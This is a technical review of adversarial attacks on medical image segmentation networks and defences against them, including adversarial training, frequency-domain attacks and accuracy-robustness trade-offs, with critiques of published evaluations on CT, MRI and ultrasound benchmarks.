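Ahmed, Loja and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Segmentation Methods Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained five networks to outline breast tumours on ultrasound, then attacked them with FGSM, PGD, a version of PGD with an l2 budget, BIM and Jitter. Two of the networks were convolutional (UResNet and DeepLabV3), and three used transformers (TransUnet, SAM and Efficient SAM, a lighter version of SAM). The transformer-based networks were markedly more vulnerable than the convolutional ones.

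This contradicts any general rule that transformers are more robust, but not Malik's measurements, which show a clear transformer advantage only for abdominal organs on CT and almost none on the one tumour dataset. The ultrasound networks also worked on 2D images rather than the 3D cubes Malik used, and SAM was pretrained on photographs, while Malik's six networks were trained from scratch.

The label "transformer" also covers quite different designs. TransUnet, UNETR and SwinUNETR all combine transformer layers with convolutions, but arrange them differently. To isolate the effect of the transformer layers, a study would have to swap them in and out of otherwise identical networks, match the clean scores, and use the same scans and attacks throughout. Neither study did this, so neither shows that the transformer layers caused its ranking.

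### Large pretrained networks

Training on much more data is another possible source of robustness. Malik and colleagues tested this with SAM-Med3D, a network for 3D scans trained on large segmentation datasets. They did not attack it directly. They gave it the perturbed scans that they had computed on their six smaller networks. Averaged over those six surrogates, its Dice scores were:

| Dataset | PGD | VAFA |
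|---|---|---|
| BTCV | 72.9 | 66.0 |
| AbdomenCT-1k | 76.8 | 70.1 |
| ACDC (cardiac MRI) | 60.5 | 45.1 |
| Hecktor (tumours) | 36.2 | 37.6 |

The paper's table of these results has no scores for unaltered scans, but PGD transfers so poorly between organ networks that the PGD scores can roughly stand in for them. On that assumption, VAFA lowered SAM-Med3D's scores by about 7 points on each abdominal dataset and 15 on cardiac MRI. The same transferred attack lowered the smaller networks' scores by an average of 41 and 46 points on the abdominal datasets and 26 on cardiac MRI. On tumours, SAM-Med3D scored so low under every attack that the test is of little use for judging its robustness.

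Malik and colleagues credit SAM-Med3D's large-scale training for its robustness. They may be right, but SAM-Med3D also had an easier test. The smaller networks shared their training scans with the surrogates used to generate the perturbations, whereas SAM-Med3D was trained on different data. SAM-type networks also usually take a prompt, such as a click on the organ to be outlined. A click placed using the true mask would give SAM-Med3D the organ's approximate location, however badly the scan had been altered.

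Attacks that use a large public network's own gradients are also a greater concern for its owner than transfer from small, unrelated networks. Anyone can download such a network and compute gradients on it, as Xia and colleagues did with SAM to defeat a version fine-tuned on abdominal CT. SAM was also among the vulnerable networks in the ultrasound study. SAM-Med3D's good results under transfer therefore do not show that it would resist a full-access attack.

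Some pretrained networks take their prompt as text. Budathoki and Dhakal (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation*, attacked one of these, CLIPSeg, with full access. CLIPSeg uses the image and text encoders of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Budathoki and Dhakal adapted it to medical images by training small added layers, called adapters, inside both encoders. They then perturbed the images by FGSM and by 40 steps of PGD. The Dice scores were:

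| Images | Clean | FGSM, 0.01 | PGD, 0.01 | FGSM, 0.03 | PGD, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps (colonoscopy) | 88.8 | 75.1 | 71.3 | 67.6 | 79.2 |
| Skin lesions (photographs) | 92.3 | 84.4 | 89.3 | 80.2 | 90.4 |
| Heart (ultrasound) | 89.9 | 76.0 | 46.6 | 73.3 | 34.2 |

The heart results show that CLIPSeg can fail badly at about the usual budget of 8/255 (0.031). The other two rows mostly reflect a badly tuned attack. On skin lesions, PGD was weaker than single-step FGSM at every budget tested. On polyps, it did less damage with a budget of 0.03 than with 0.01, although the larger budget allows every perturbation the smaller one does. At the largest budget, 0.5, PGD still left a score of 82.7 on skin lesions, even though an attacker with that budget could erase the image by turning every pixel the same grey if intensities ran from 0 to 1.

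Budathoki and Dhakal conclude that greyscale images are more vulnerable than colour ones, but this conclusion depends heavily on their faulty PGD results. FGSM, which has no step size to mistune, lowered the score for colour polyp images more than the score for greyscale heart images at budgets of 0.03 and 0.1. Budathoki and Dhakal suggest that an attack on one channel of a colour image leaves information in the other two, but FGSM and PGD both change all three channels at once.

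The study had no conventional network for comparison, so it cannot show whether text guidance makes segmentation more or less robust. It also left the text prompt unaltered. A network that accepts a phrase or a click gives an attacker a second input to manipulate, and attacks on the image alone do not measure that risk.

### Adding wider context

The designs above were built for accuracy, and any robustness is a side effect. An early attempt to build it in deliberately was the Non-Local Context Encoder, which He, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Local Context Encoder*, added to convolutional networks. Convolutions are local, but the new module lets every position draw on every other one:

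yᵢ = (1/C) · Σⱼ exp(θ(xᵢ)ᵀφ(xⱼ)) · g(xⱼ).

Here xᵢ is the list of features at position i, θ, φ and g are learned matrices, and C makes the weights add up to 1. Positions with similar features get large weights. The weighted sum is essentially the operation transformer layers perform. The module adds a transformed version of yᵢ to the original features. It then summarises the whole image by comparing the features with a small set of learned reference patterns, and uses that summary to strengthen or weaken each feature channel.

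He et al. gave two reasons why this should help. Averaging over related positions should dilute the noise at any one of them. Anatomy is also fairly constant, so the left lung gives information about the right one, and an attacker would have to disturb both.

He and colleagues tested the idea on chest X-rays and skin lesions, using an iterative form of FGSM that pushed predictions towards the inverse of the true mask. At a perturbation budget of 32 on the 0–255 scale, four times the usual one, the lung network's Dice score fell only from 0.971 to 0.963, while the skin network's fell from 0.907 to 0.801. They attribute the larger drop to the scarcity of context in skin images. Five other networks did worse on both tasks. Adding the module to each of the five made it more robust on the X-rays.

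The lung result is hard to believe as a measure of worst-case robustness, because the network had no adversarial training and undefended networks usually collapse at much smaller perturbation budgets. The theory behind it is also weak. An attacker can choose changes that reinforce one another after averaging, whereas random noise cancels out. And an l-infinity budget limits the change to each pixel separately, so the attacker can disturb both lungs as strongly as one.

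With only two labels, targeting the inverse mask concentrates the attack on pixels the network still labels correctly, as a good segmentation attack should. But the module may have caused gradient masking, and He and colleagues report no other attack that could rule this out. Square Attack, or perturbations transferred from a network without the module, would be a simple check. Later results also count against context as a general defence. UNETR's transformer layers also use wide context, and the heart's anatomy is about as constant as that of the lungs, yet PGD cut UNETR's score on cardiac MRI by 71%.

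### Random layers

Another approach is to make the network different each time it runs. *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat, 2026) does this in Robust-MAIL, a network that combines several types of medical image. Some of its convolution filters are random instead of learned. It also adds random noise, scaled by learned weights, to its attention maps, which determine how strongly each feature counts. Like ROG, it also relies on adversarial training.

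The attacker computes a perturbation on one random draw of the filters and noise, and the network then processes the perturbed image with a fresh draw. In effect, this turns a full-access attack into a transfer attack between two versions of the same network. An attacker who knows about the defence can get round this by computing the gradient for many draws and using the average,

ḡ = (1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓJ(θ, rₖ, x, y),

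where rₖ is the k-th random draw and K the number of draws. Effects specific to one draw tend to cancel, which leaves a direction that harms the network whatever the next draw turns out to be. This averaging is the standard adaptive attack on a randomised defence, and the paper's main text reports no test with it.

The tests it does report have other weaknesses. The stated PGD step size is 10/255, for a budget of 4/255. Each pixel's permitted range is then at most 8/255 wide, so every step moves the pixel to one end of the range, and extra steps cannot make fine corrections. Dhar and colleagues ran AutoAttack as a black-box attack from another network, ResNet101, which makes it a transfer test as well. AutoAttack did less damage than PGD on all six datasets in the comparison. On skin lesions, for example, Robust-MAIL's accuracy was 78.6% under AutoAttack and 65.6% under PGD.

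Those percentages are for classification. Dhar and colleagues tested the ordinary version, MAIL, on four segmentation datasets, where it reached Dice scores of 91 to 95 on unaltered images, but all the attack results in the main text are for whole-image labels. For skin lesions, accuracy under attack was 0% with neither random component and 65.6% with both. Nearly all the measured robustness thus depended on the randomness, which an averaging attack would target. Robust-MAIL can't count as evidence for robust segmentation until someone tests it against that attack on a segmentation task. A randomised network may also outline the same scan slightly differently each time, which would complicate tracking a tumour's growth.

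## Adversarial training of segmentation networks

Adversarial training changes the images a network learns from but not the network's design. The developer attacks the network during training and teaches it to produce the correct mask anyway. Dong and colleagues describe adversarial training as the defence that has received the most attention. On medical images, it clearly helps against the kind of attack used in training. How far the protection extends to other attacks is much less certain, and most of the tests used attacks that are weak by current standards.

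### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss on unaltered scans. Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on the worst permitted version of each scan:

min over θ: the mean of [ max J(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the developer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it, usually with PGD. One training step then goes as follows:

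1. Draw a batch of image cubes with their true masks.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run k steps of PGD on the cubes.
3. Run the attacked cubes through the network and compute the segmentation loss against the true masks, which stay the same because the anatomy has not changed.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights to lower the loss.
5. Discard the perturbations and start again with the next batch.

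Step 5 is necessary because a perturbation fits one set of weights and becomes outdated as the weights change. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, tried a shortcut on a network that detects faint objects in CT images. They generated adversarial examples against one version of the network, retrained it on them and repeated the cycle. This did not make the network more robust.

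Many developers train on clean and attacked images together, with the loss

α · J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · J(θ, x + δ, y),

and set α to 0.5. Equal weighting has a poor record on photographs, where the networks that Halmosi and colleagues tested after such training had almost no robustness to strong attacks.

Adversarial training also depends on the strength of the inner attack. If the attack is weak, the network can reach a low training loss through gradient masking instead of robustness, and testing with the same attack would not reveal the problem.

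### The cost in 3D and "Free" training

An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Adversarial training with k-step PGD adds k more of each, so training takes roughly k + 1 times as long. With ten attack steps, a 3D network that normally trains in two days would need about three weeks. Memory use hardly grows, because the attack steps run one after another.

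Dong and colleagues measured how much adversarial training slows the training of a 2D U-Net. One pass through 2,000 skin lesion images took 13.8 seconds with ordinary training and 148.5 seconds with adversarial training. The figures for chest X-rays were 14.4 and 155.0 seconds. Adversarial training took about 10.8 times as long in both cases, which would be consistent with a ten-step attack. Over 100 epochs, training time on skin lesions rose from 23 minutes to just over four hours. That is manageable, but volumetric networks take far longer to train even without adversarial training.

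Shafahi and colleagues published a cheaper method in 2019 under the name "Free" adversarial training. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also deliver the gradient for the voxels at almost no extra cost. PGD training uses only the voxel gradient during the attack and only the weight gradient during the update. Free training uses both from every pass:

1. Take a batch and add the perturbation left over from the previous batch.
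2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep both gradients.
3. Move the weights to lower the loss.
4. Move the perturbation by the sign of the voxel gradient to raise the loss, and clip it to the budget ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the batch has been through the network m times, then go on to the next batch.

With m = 5, five passes yield five weight updates, whereas PGD training with four attack steps uses five passes for a single update. Shafahi and colleagues divided the number of epochs by m, so that the total computation stayed close to that of ordinary training.

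The saving probably comes with a weaker attack. Each batch starts with a perturbation computed for other images, which in 3D training come from other patients and parts of the body. The perturbation needs a few replays to adapt to the new cubes, and the network's weights change at every replay.

### ROG on ten segmentation tasks

Daza and colleagues applied Free training to 3D medical segmentation in 2021. Their network, ROG, arranges its processing nodes in a triangular lattice with four resolutions and connects each node to the levels above and below it. It has 2.6 million parameters, a tenth as many as the comparable network UNet++, partly to limit the computation needed for adversarial training. They also chose swish, an activation function with a smooth gradient, because earlier work had found that smooth gradients help adversarial training.

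ROG's small size may limit its robustness. When Dong and colleagues adversarially trained two classifiers on retinal photographs, the large one kept 72% of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack and the small one kept 54%. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison for segmentation.

Daza and colleagues fine-tuned ROG with a budget of 8/255 and five replays on each of the ten tasks in the Medical Segmentation Decathlon. They used 80% of the scans for training and the rest for the attacks. Free training generally made the network more robust, with the largest gains for big structures such as the liver and for clearly bounded ones such as the left atrium. Small and indistinct targets gained less. The defence may therefore help least with tumours, which matter most to an oncologist but are often small and indistinct.

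Daza's group also attacked nnU-Net, a system that configures a U-Net automatically for each task and had won the Decathlon. On unaltered liver scans, ROG and nnU-Net drew similar outlines. The group then attacked both with five steps of AutoPGD-CE, a stronger variant of PGD from AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255. ROG's masks hardly changed, while nnU-Net's degraded badly and lost the tumour completely. Many of the false regions followed high-contrast edges in the scan, which Daza and colleagues attribute to a bias from the training data or from small convolution filters.

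This contrast is weak evidence about the two designs, because nnU-Net had only ordinary training. Comparing ROG with and without Free training isolates the effect of the defence. Free training helped on most tasks, but the size of the benefit varied considerably.

The attacks were also short, with five steps in the main experiments and up to 20 in a supplementary test at 8/255. On photographs, much longer attacks reduced an adversarially trained network's score to zero, although the network had seemed robust to ten steps of PGD. ROG does not appear to have been tested this way, so its true robustness could be much lower than reported.

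### Training on frequency attacks

Hanif and colleagues replaced PGD in the inner problem with VAFA, their attack on a scan's frequency coefficients. They call the result volumetric adversarial frequency-domain training (VAFT). For each batch, VAFA computes an attacked version x′ of every scan x, and the network then learns from a loss with three terms:

L = L_Dice(f(x), y) + L_Dice(f(x′), y) + L_fr.

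The first term rewards a correct mask on the unaltered scan and the second a correct mask on the attacked one. The third is the frequency consistency loss,

L_fr = ‖DCT(f(x)) − DCT(f(x′))‖₁.

Here f(x) is the network's raw scores, before conversion to probabilities. The software applies the 3D discrete cosine transform to the scores for both versions of the scan and sums the absolute differences between the coefficients. L_fr does not involve the true mask, so it would be zero for a network that gave the same wrong scores on both scans. Only the two Dice terms train the network to match the true mask.

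Hanif and colleagues chose this loss because their attack works on frequencies. The mathematics suggests that the loss also penalises isolated errors far more than smooth shifts, because it sums absolute values. The standard DCT preserves the l2 norm, so with squared differences the loss would be the same as a voxel-by-voxel comparison of the scores. If the scores for one label shift evenly across a whole cube, the change appears in a single coefficient. An equally large change (in l2 norm) in one voxel spreads over nearly all the coefficients, and in a cube of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels their absolute values add up to several hundred times as much. An ordinary l1 penalty on the voxel scores would penalise the smooth shift more.

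It is unknown whether this accounts for any of the benefit. Hanif and colleagues trained networks with and without L_fr, but they did not train one with a consistency loss on the voxels instead, which would have tested whether the transform matters.

The formula also omits how L_fr is scaled, which anyone reproducing the method would need to know. For 14 labels and a cube 96 voxels on each side, L_fr sums about 12.4 million differences. A mean difference of 0.001 would give a value of about 12,400, while each Dice loss is at most 1. The paper gives no weights for the three terms, so the code presumably averages or rescales L_fr.

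VAFT takes a lot of computation. If training used the same 20 attack steps as the paper's tests, every update would need about 22 forward and backward passes, plus the transforms. VAFT also gives clean and attacked scans equal weight, the mixture that failed on photographs. The comparison is indirect because the networks, images and attacks all differ, but it is a reason to use a harder test than 20 steps of PGD or VAFA.

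### Adjusting the attack during training

Most adversarial training uses the same number of attack steps throughout. This wastes computation early on, because a network that has learned little is easy to fool. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Guided Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training*, start with few steps and use the size of the loss gradient at the attacked images to decide when to add more. The attack already computes this gradient, so using it adds almost no computation.

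Three of that paper's four authors, joined by Zeyu Fu, then developed the approach for 3D medical scans. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-adaptive Adversarial Training for Robust Medical Segmentation*, base their method on the network's Lipschitz constant. This is the smallest number K for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. If K is 5, a perturbation of length 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.5. A network with a small constant cannot react violently to a small change.

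The argument has two parts:

- The theoretical part uses PAC-Bayes analysis, which bounds a network's expected error on new data by its training error plus a penalty for how much the network depends on the details of its training set. Wang, Fu and colleagues apply this to 3D segmentation under attack and conclude that a lower Lipschitz constant benefits robustness.
- The second part is empirical. They observed that changing the number of attack steps during training can lower the constant, so their method adjusts the number as training proceeds.

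Wang, Fu and colleagues tested their method on the Medical Segmentation Decathlon. Their code, released as *SEAT*, builds on ROG's and can fine-tune an existing network or train one adversarially from scratch. It can also load SegResNet and a U-Net, so the method does not depend on ROG's lattice architecture.

A falling Lipschitz constant is encouraging but does not establish robustness by itself. Halving all of a network's raw scores halves the constant, but the labels stay the same and are no harder to change, because the gap between the two highest scores also halves. A voxel's label is protected when the constant is low relative to that gap. The constant is also hard to measure, because the steepest gradient found gives only a lower bound, which can fall while the true value stays high.

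*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) trains general image segmentation networks against an attack that first perturbs the pixels the network is least sure of, then spreads step by step to pixels with higher confidence. The reasoning is that ordinary attacks ignore how neighbouring regions depend on one another, so a network trained on them never learns to withstand an error that spreads. The idea could suit organ segmentation, where masks often fail first at faint boundaries, but it still needs testing on medical scans.

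### A benchmark on skin lesions and lungs

Dong and colleagues included segmentation in the adversarial-training benchmark of their survey. They trained a U-Net to outline skin lesions on photographs and another to outline lungs on chest X-rays, each with 2,000 training images, and attacked both with 20 steps of PGD. The table gives the Dice scores left by attacks that raised the Dice loss:

| Images | Training | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
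|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Ordinary | 0.663 | 0.450 | 0.243 | 0.140 |
| Skin lesions | Adversarial | 0.853 | 0.838 | 0.803 | 0.694 |
| Lungs | Ordinary | 0.807 | 0.610 | 0.391 | 0.246 |
| Lungs | Adversarial | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.932 | 0.860 |

The gains are very large, and the loss on unaltered images was less than 0.02. Segmentation was more robust for the lungs, which are big and vary little in shape, than for the skin lesions, in line with what Daza's group saw for the liver.

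The choice of attack loss also mattered less after adversarial training. At 8/255, attacks through cross-entropy, an IoU loss and the Dice loss left the ordinary skin network with Dice scores of 0.255, 0.193 and 0.140. The adversarially trained network scored between 0.694 and 0.700 under all three. So the defence was not limited to one loss function, although PGD was the only attack that the survey ran on segmentation networks. (Its classifiers also faced FGSM, AutoAttack and others.)

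Small differences in these results are somewhat suspect. Under the weakest attack using the IoU loss, the defended lung network's listed Dice score is 0.987, up from 0.981 on unaltered images, yet its IoU fell. It is very unlikely that both changes are correct.

Dong's group also transferred perturbations from a second network, SegNet. At 8/255, those computed with cross-entropy lowered the ordinary lung network's Dice score from 0.988 to 0.856 and the defended network's from 0.981 to 0.980. This comparison may overstate the protection because the surrogate was apparently an ordinary network, whose gradients may have little in common with those of a defended one. An attacker who suspected adversarial training could train the surrogate the same way.

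According to the survey, Liu and colleagues found that defensive distillation resisted FGSM better than adversarial training did on MRI scans of brain tumours. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the output probabilities of the first. However, FGSM is a one-step attack, and in 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated defensive distillation in classification with an iterative attack now named after them.

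### A U-Net for testing CT settings

Balli and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner attack in their 2026 study of a "model observer", a network that stands in for human readers when a hospital tunes its CT settings to lower the radiation dose. The network is built as a U-Net but does not produce a mask, so the evidence for segmentation is indirect. Its encoder outputs a confidence score from 0 to 3 for the presence of a faint object, and its decoder produces a heat map of the object's location. The images showed a plastic test object with cylindrical inserts 3 to 7 mm wide.

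The attack has no fixed budget. It searches for the smallest l2 change that produces a wrong answer, by minimising

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(Z_y − max Zᵢ, −κ),

where Z_y is the network's score for the correct class, max Zᵢ is the highest score among the others, and c sets the balance between a small change and a wrong answer. The second part stops falling once a wrong class leads by the margin κ.

Balli and colleagues tried two forms of adversarial training. One attacked only the confidence score, and the other attacked both the score and the location, using a separate loss for each. They did not train against attacks on location alone. Both forms gave clean and attacked images equal weight.

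Before adversarial training, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 52% of images when aimed at the score and on 55% when aimed at the location. Training against attacks on the score reduced the success rate to 7%, and joint training reduced it to 13%. Balli and colleagues discuss both lower figures as evidence about the encoder, so both probably refer to attacks on the score. If so, defending the location as well slightly weakened the defence of the score. They call the two results comparable, but the difference is about three times its standard error.

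Training against attacks on the score also made the location harder to attack with FGSM, at least for small and moderate perturbations. This is most likely because the two tasks share an encoder, whose features became more stable for both. If segmentation networks behave the same way, attacking one output during training might protect others that use the same features, such as a tumour mask and a diagnosis.

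The 7% understates the share of images that an attacker can change. FGSM still succeeded on about 60% of images against the same defended network at a budget of 0.1. Damaging perturbations therefore existed for most images, but the Carlini-Wagner attack failed to find them even though it has no limit on perturbation size. Even on the undefended network, it succeeded less often than FGSM at its best (about 75%). Poor gradients may be one cause, because Balli and colleagues had to convert a single continuous score into four artificial class scores to run the attack.

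The defence looks better at small budgets. FGSM almost never fooled the defended network at budgets up to 0.01, where it had often fooled the original network. A multi-step attack at that budget would show whether the gain is real.

The study also used 93 standard measures of intensity and texture on 723 pairs of images to examine what the successful attacks had altered. Overall brightness statistics hardly changed. The clearest change was in a measure of asymmetry in local texture, which rose by about 35% in successful FGSM attacks on the score and by 20% in successful Carlini-Wagner attacks. These are correlations, but they suggest that the network relied on fine texture that human readers do not use.

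### Attacks that the network did not meet in training

The main objection to adversarial training is that its objective lowers the loss only on perturbations that the inner attack can produce. Training against PGD therefore does not guarantee robustness to VAFA, which is not bound by PGD's limit on how much each voxel can change.

Hanif and colleagues tested this by attacking each trained network with methods not used in its training. A UNETR trained against PGD scored 65.5 under PGD but only 42.5 under VAFA, while the VAFT version scored about 66 under both. This supports the objection, but some protection from PGD training did carry over to VAFA. The undefended UNETR had scored 62.7 under PGD and 32.2 under VAFA, so PGD training added about three points against PGD and ten against VAFA. Because the gain against PGD was so small, this test, with its coarse attack steps, can show little about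 how well either kind of training resists voxel attacks.

The four studies with attack results differ in how far their tests departed from the training attack:

| Study | Attack used in training | Different conditions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Daza and colleagues | Free training, budget 8/255 | AutoPGD, FAB-T and Square Attack; budgets up to 16/255 |
| Hanif and colleagues | One voxel attack or VAFA | Voxel attacks on VAFA-trained networks, and the reverse |
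| Dong and colleagues | PGD | PGD through other losses or from another network |
| Balli and colleagues | Gradient attack on one or both tasks | Carlini-Wagner attack; FGSM at many budgets |

Only Hanif's group switched to a fundamentally different kind of change to the scan. Daza's tests included a gradient-free search, which guards against gradient masking, but stayed within the same l-infinity limit. None of the four tested speckle at a boundary, a universal perturbation or a targeted attack that imposes a plausible false mask.

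Training on several kinds of attack is an obvious remedy, although each added attack slows training. Dong and colleagues included MPAdvT, a method for medical images that trains on multiple perturbations, in the classification part of their benchmark. It beat ordinary PGD training by about 1.5 percentage points on both multi-class tasks under AutoAttack at 8/255. They did not apply it to segmentation.

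Adversarial training can also be combined with a defence that does not depend on a particular training attack. Lu and colleagues (2025) designed a wavelet module that gives a network a filtered copy of the image, and they report that it improves robustness with or without adversarial training. The combination still needs testing against adaptive attacks.

Balli and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may also help a network cope with image changes that are not attacks, such as those caused by new scanners and protocols. This would be more useful to most hospitals than resistance to attackers. However, all the images in their study came from a single scanner, so they could not test the idea.

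## What robustness costs on unaltered scans

Nearly all the scans a hospital processes are unaltered, so even a small loss of accuracy on them could affect far more patients than an attack would. Adversarial training is reputed to cause such a loss. Measured changes on medical images range from a slight gain to a loss of about ten Dice points, and the largest losses are probably not due to robustness alone.

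### Weak evidence that adds up

The best-known explanation comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They built an artificial classification task in which a trade-off is unavoidable. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals the label with probability p, say 95%, and has the opposite sign otherwise.
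- Each of d weak features is a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is tiny.

A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but the average of all of them is very accurate. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average is centred 0.03 from zero on the correct side, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99% of the time. The strong feature is right only 95% of the time, so ordinary training relies on the weak ones.

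An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The average of the weak features then indicates the wrong label as reliably as it indicated the right one before. The same budget hardly affects the strong feature, whose two values are 2 apart.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this task has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). For p = 0.95 that limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can reach at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy both on clean inputs and under attack. More training data would not remove this trade-off, because it is a property of the task.

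The proof assumes two labels, an imperfect strong feature, independent weak features and an attack budget at least as large as the gap between the weak features' means under the two labels. A faint tumour on CT fits these assumptions fairly closely. Suppose a liver tumour is 10 HU darker than the tissue around it, with voxel noise of about 20 HU. A single voxel is too noisy to identify the tumour reliably, but an average over 1,000 voxels separates it from the liver easily. A budget of 8/255 is 12.5 HU on a common CT window, which lets an attacker brighten the whole tumour until it matches the liver.

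The conflict extends to contrasts of up to 25 HU. An attacker could produce the same image from two otherwise identical scans by brightening a tumour in one by half its contrast and darkening the matching patch of healthy liver in the other by the same amount, so no network can label both correctly. To be fully robust at that budget, a network would have to ignore faint tumours unless a stronger sign, such as a displaced vessel, revealed them. The lungs differ from the surrounding tissue by hundreds of HU, so by this argument robustness should reduce the accuracy of lung segmentation on unaltered scans little or not at all.

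### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from a simple identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered examples that a classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for a permitted perturbation to change its prediction.

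Lowering the error on clean data can raise the extra error that attacks cause, and vice versa. In Zhang's example, the inputs lie on a line divided into stretches of length ε, and the correct label alternates from one stretch to the next. A classifier that labels every stretch correctly makes no errors on clean data, but an attacker can fool it every time. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

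Their training method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term in the loss:

L(f(x), y) + β · max L(f(x), f(x + δ)), taken over all permitted δ.

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any change in the output under attack, whether or not the original output was right. The weight β, which appears as 1/λ in the paper, sets the balance between the two terms. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still uses Zhang's recommended weight of 6 and finds δ with ten PGD steps.

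Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7%. Raising it further to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. On handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point. The loss evidently depends on the task, and Zhang's group suggests that digits are easier.

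The second term of the TRADES loss does not use the true label, so developers could also compute it on scans without outlines. This would be useful in medicine, where outlines are expensive. The frequency consistency loss of Hanif and colleagues does not use the true label either, but they add it to the usual loss on attacked scans, which is not part of TRADES.

### From one label to a whole mask

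The identity needs no special assumptions, but the theorems that justify the TRADES loss cover only two labels and a family of losses for which minimising the loss leads to the same decisions as minimising the number of errors. Zhang's group describes its extension to more labels as a heuristic. The theorem that shows the bound is tight relies on a data distribution constructed for the purpose, so it does not imply that the trade-off exists for CT scans.

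For segmentation, one can apply the identity to each voxel and average the results. This allows the attacker a different perturbation for every voxel, but a real attack must use one perturbation for the whole scan, so the sum of the two averages is an upper limit on the share of voxels it can make wrong.

The Dice score is not an average over voxels, so it needs another approach. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) counts a mask as correct if its Dice score exceeds a threshold and as wrong otherwise. The identity then holds exactly for whole scans, and boundary error is the share of acceptable masks that an attacker can push below the threshold. However, this method does not count a gradual decline in Dice score as a loss if the score stays above the threshold.

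### Can better training avoid the loss?

A trade-off between accuracy and robustness in a constructed example does not prove that real scans have one. If no two possible scans with different correct masks lay within 2ε of each other, some function would be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Any loss of accuracy would then come from too little data or the training method. Scans of faint tumours probably violate this condition at the usual ε, but scans of sharply bounded organs may satisfy it.

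The evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of training data contributes to the loss of clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues cite earlier work showing that robust networks may need more training examples than ordinary ones, which would explain part of the loss. In their own experiments, however, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were few, especially on handwritten digits, and reduced it when there were many. They attribute the improvement to adversarial training acting as a form of data augmentation. Medical datasets are often small enough for this benefit to matter.

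There is better evidence that the training method matters. Ma and Liang (2022), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of DNNs*, trained 2D versions of nnU-Net on MRI scans of the heart, hippocampus and prostate. Standard adversarial training perturbs every image by up to the same budget. When they raised that budget, the networks coped better with large perturbations but did worse on unaltered and lightly perturbed images. Their alternative gives each training image its own budget:

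1. Attack the image within its current budget and compute the loss.
2. If the loss is below the average loss on clean images, increase the budget by a fixed step.
3. Otherwise, reset the budget to the average of its old value and the size of the perturbation just used.

Ma and Liang report that this method lost less clean accuracy than standard adversarial training and resisted 100-step PGD better, with almost the same training time. If the tumour argument is right, the method would arrive at small budgets for images with faint targets, reducing robustness where it conflicts most with accuracy. The test sets contained only three heart scans, five prostate scans and 35 hippocampus scans.

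In results from outside medicine too, a better method reduces the loss of accuracy on unaltered images but does not eliminate it. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning networks that recognise places in photographs. On one network, the new method reached a robust score of 47.3 while losing 4.6 points on unaltered photographs. Plain adversarial training beat that score only after losing 14.3 points, though it eventually reached 56.1. On CIFAR-10, *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that including more unaltered images in training generally raised clean accuracy, with no consistent effect on robustness at larger budgets.

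Lu and colleagues added random noise inside a thyroid ultrasound segmentation network during training. The Dice score on unaltered scans fell from 88.5 to 88.2, while the score under PGD attack rose from 50.2 to 62.8. Adding their wavelet module raised the scores to 89.1 and 65.4. The gain under attack is less certain than the small drop on unaltered scans, because a stronger attack might remove much of the gain.

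### Clean and attacked scores of UNETR and UNETR++

Hanif and colleagues published the most detailed comparison on 3D scans. They trained UNETR and UNETR++ on the BTCV abdominal scans against several attacks, including random noise and BIM, an iterative form of FGSM that closely resembles PGD. Dice scores on the 12 test scans were:

| Network | Defence in training | Clean | PGD | FGSM | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
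| UNETR | None | 74.3 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 32.2 |
| UNETR | PGD | 73.5 | 65.5 | 65.7 | 42.5 |
| UNETR | FGSM | 72.4 | 64.8 | 66.3 | 39.0 |
| UNETR | BIM | 75.1 | 67.8 | 68.3 | 46.0 |
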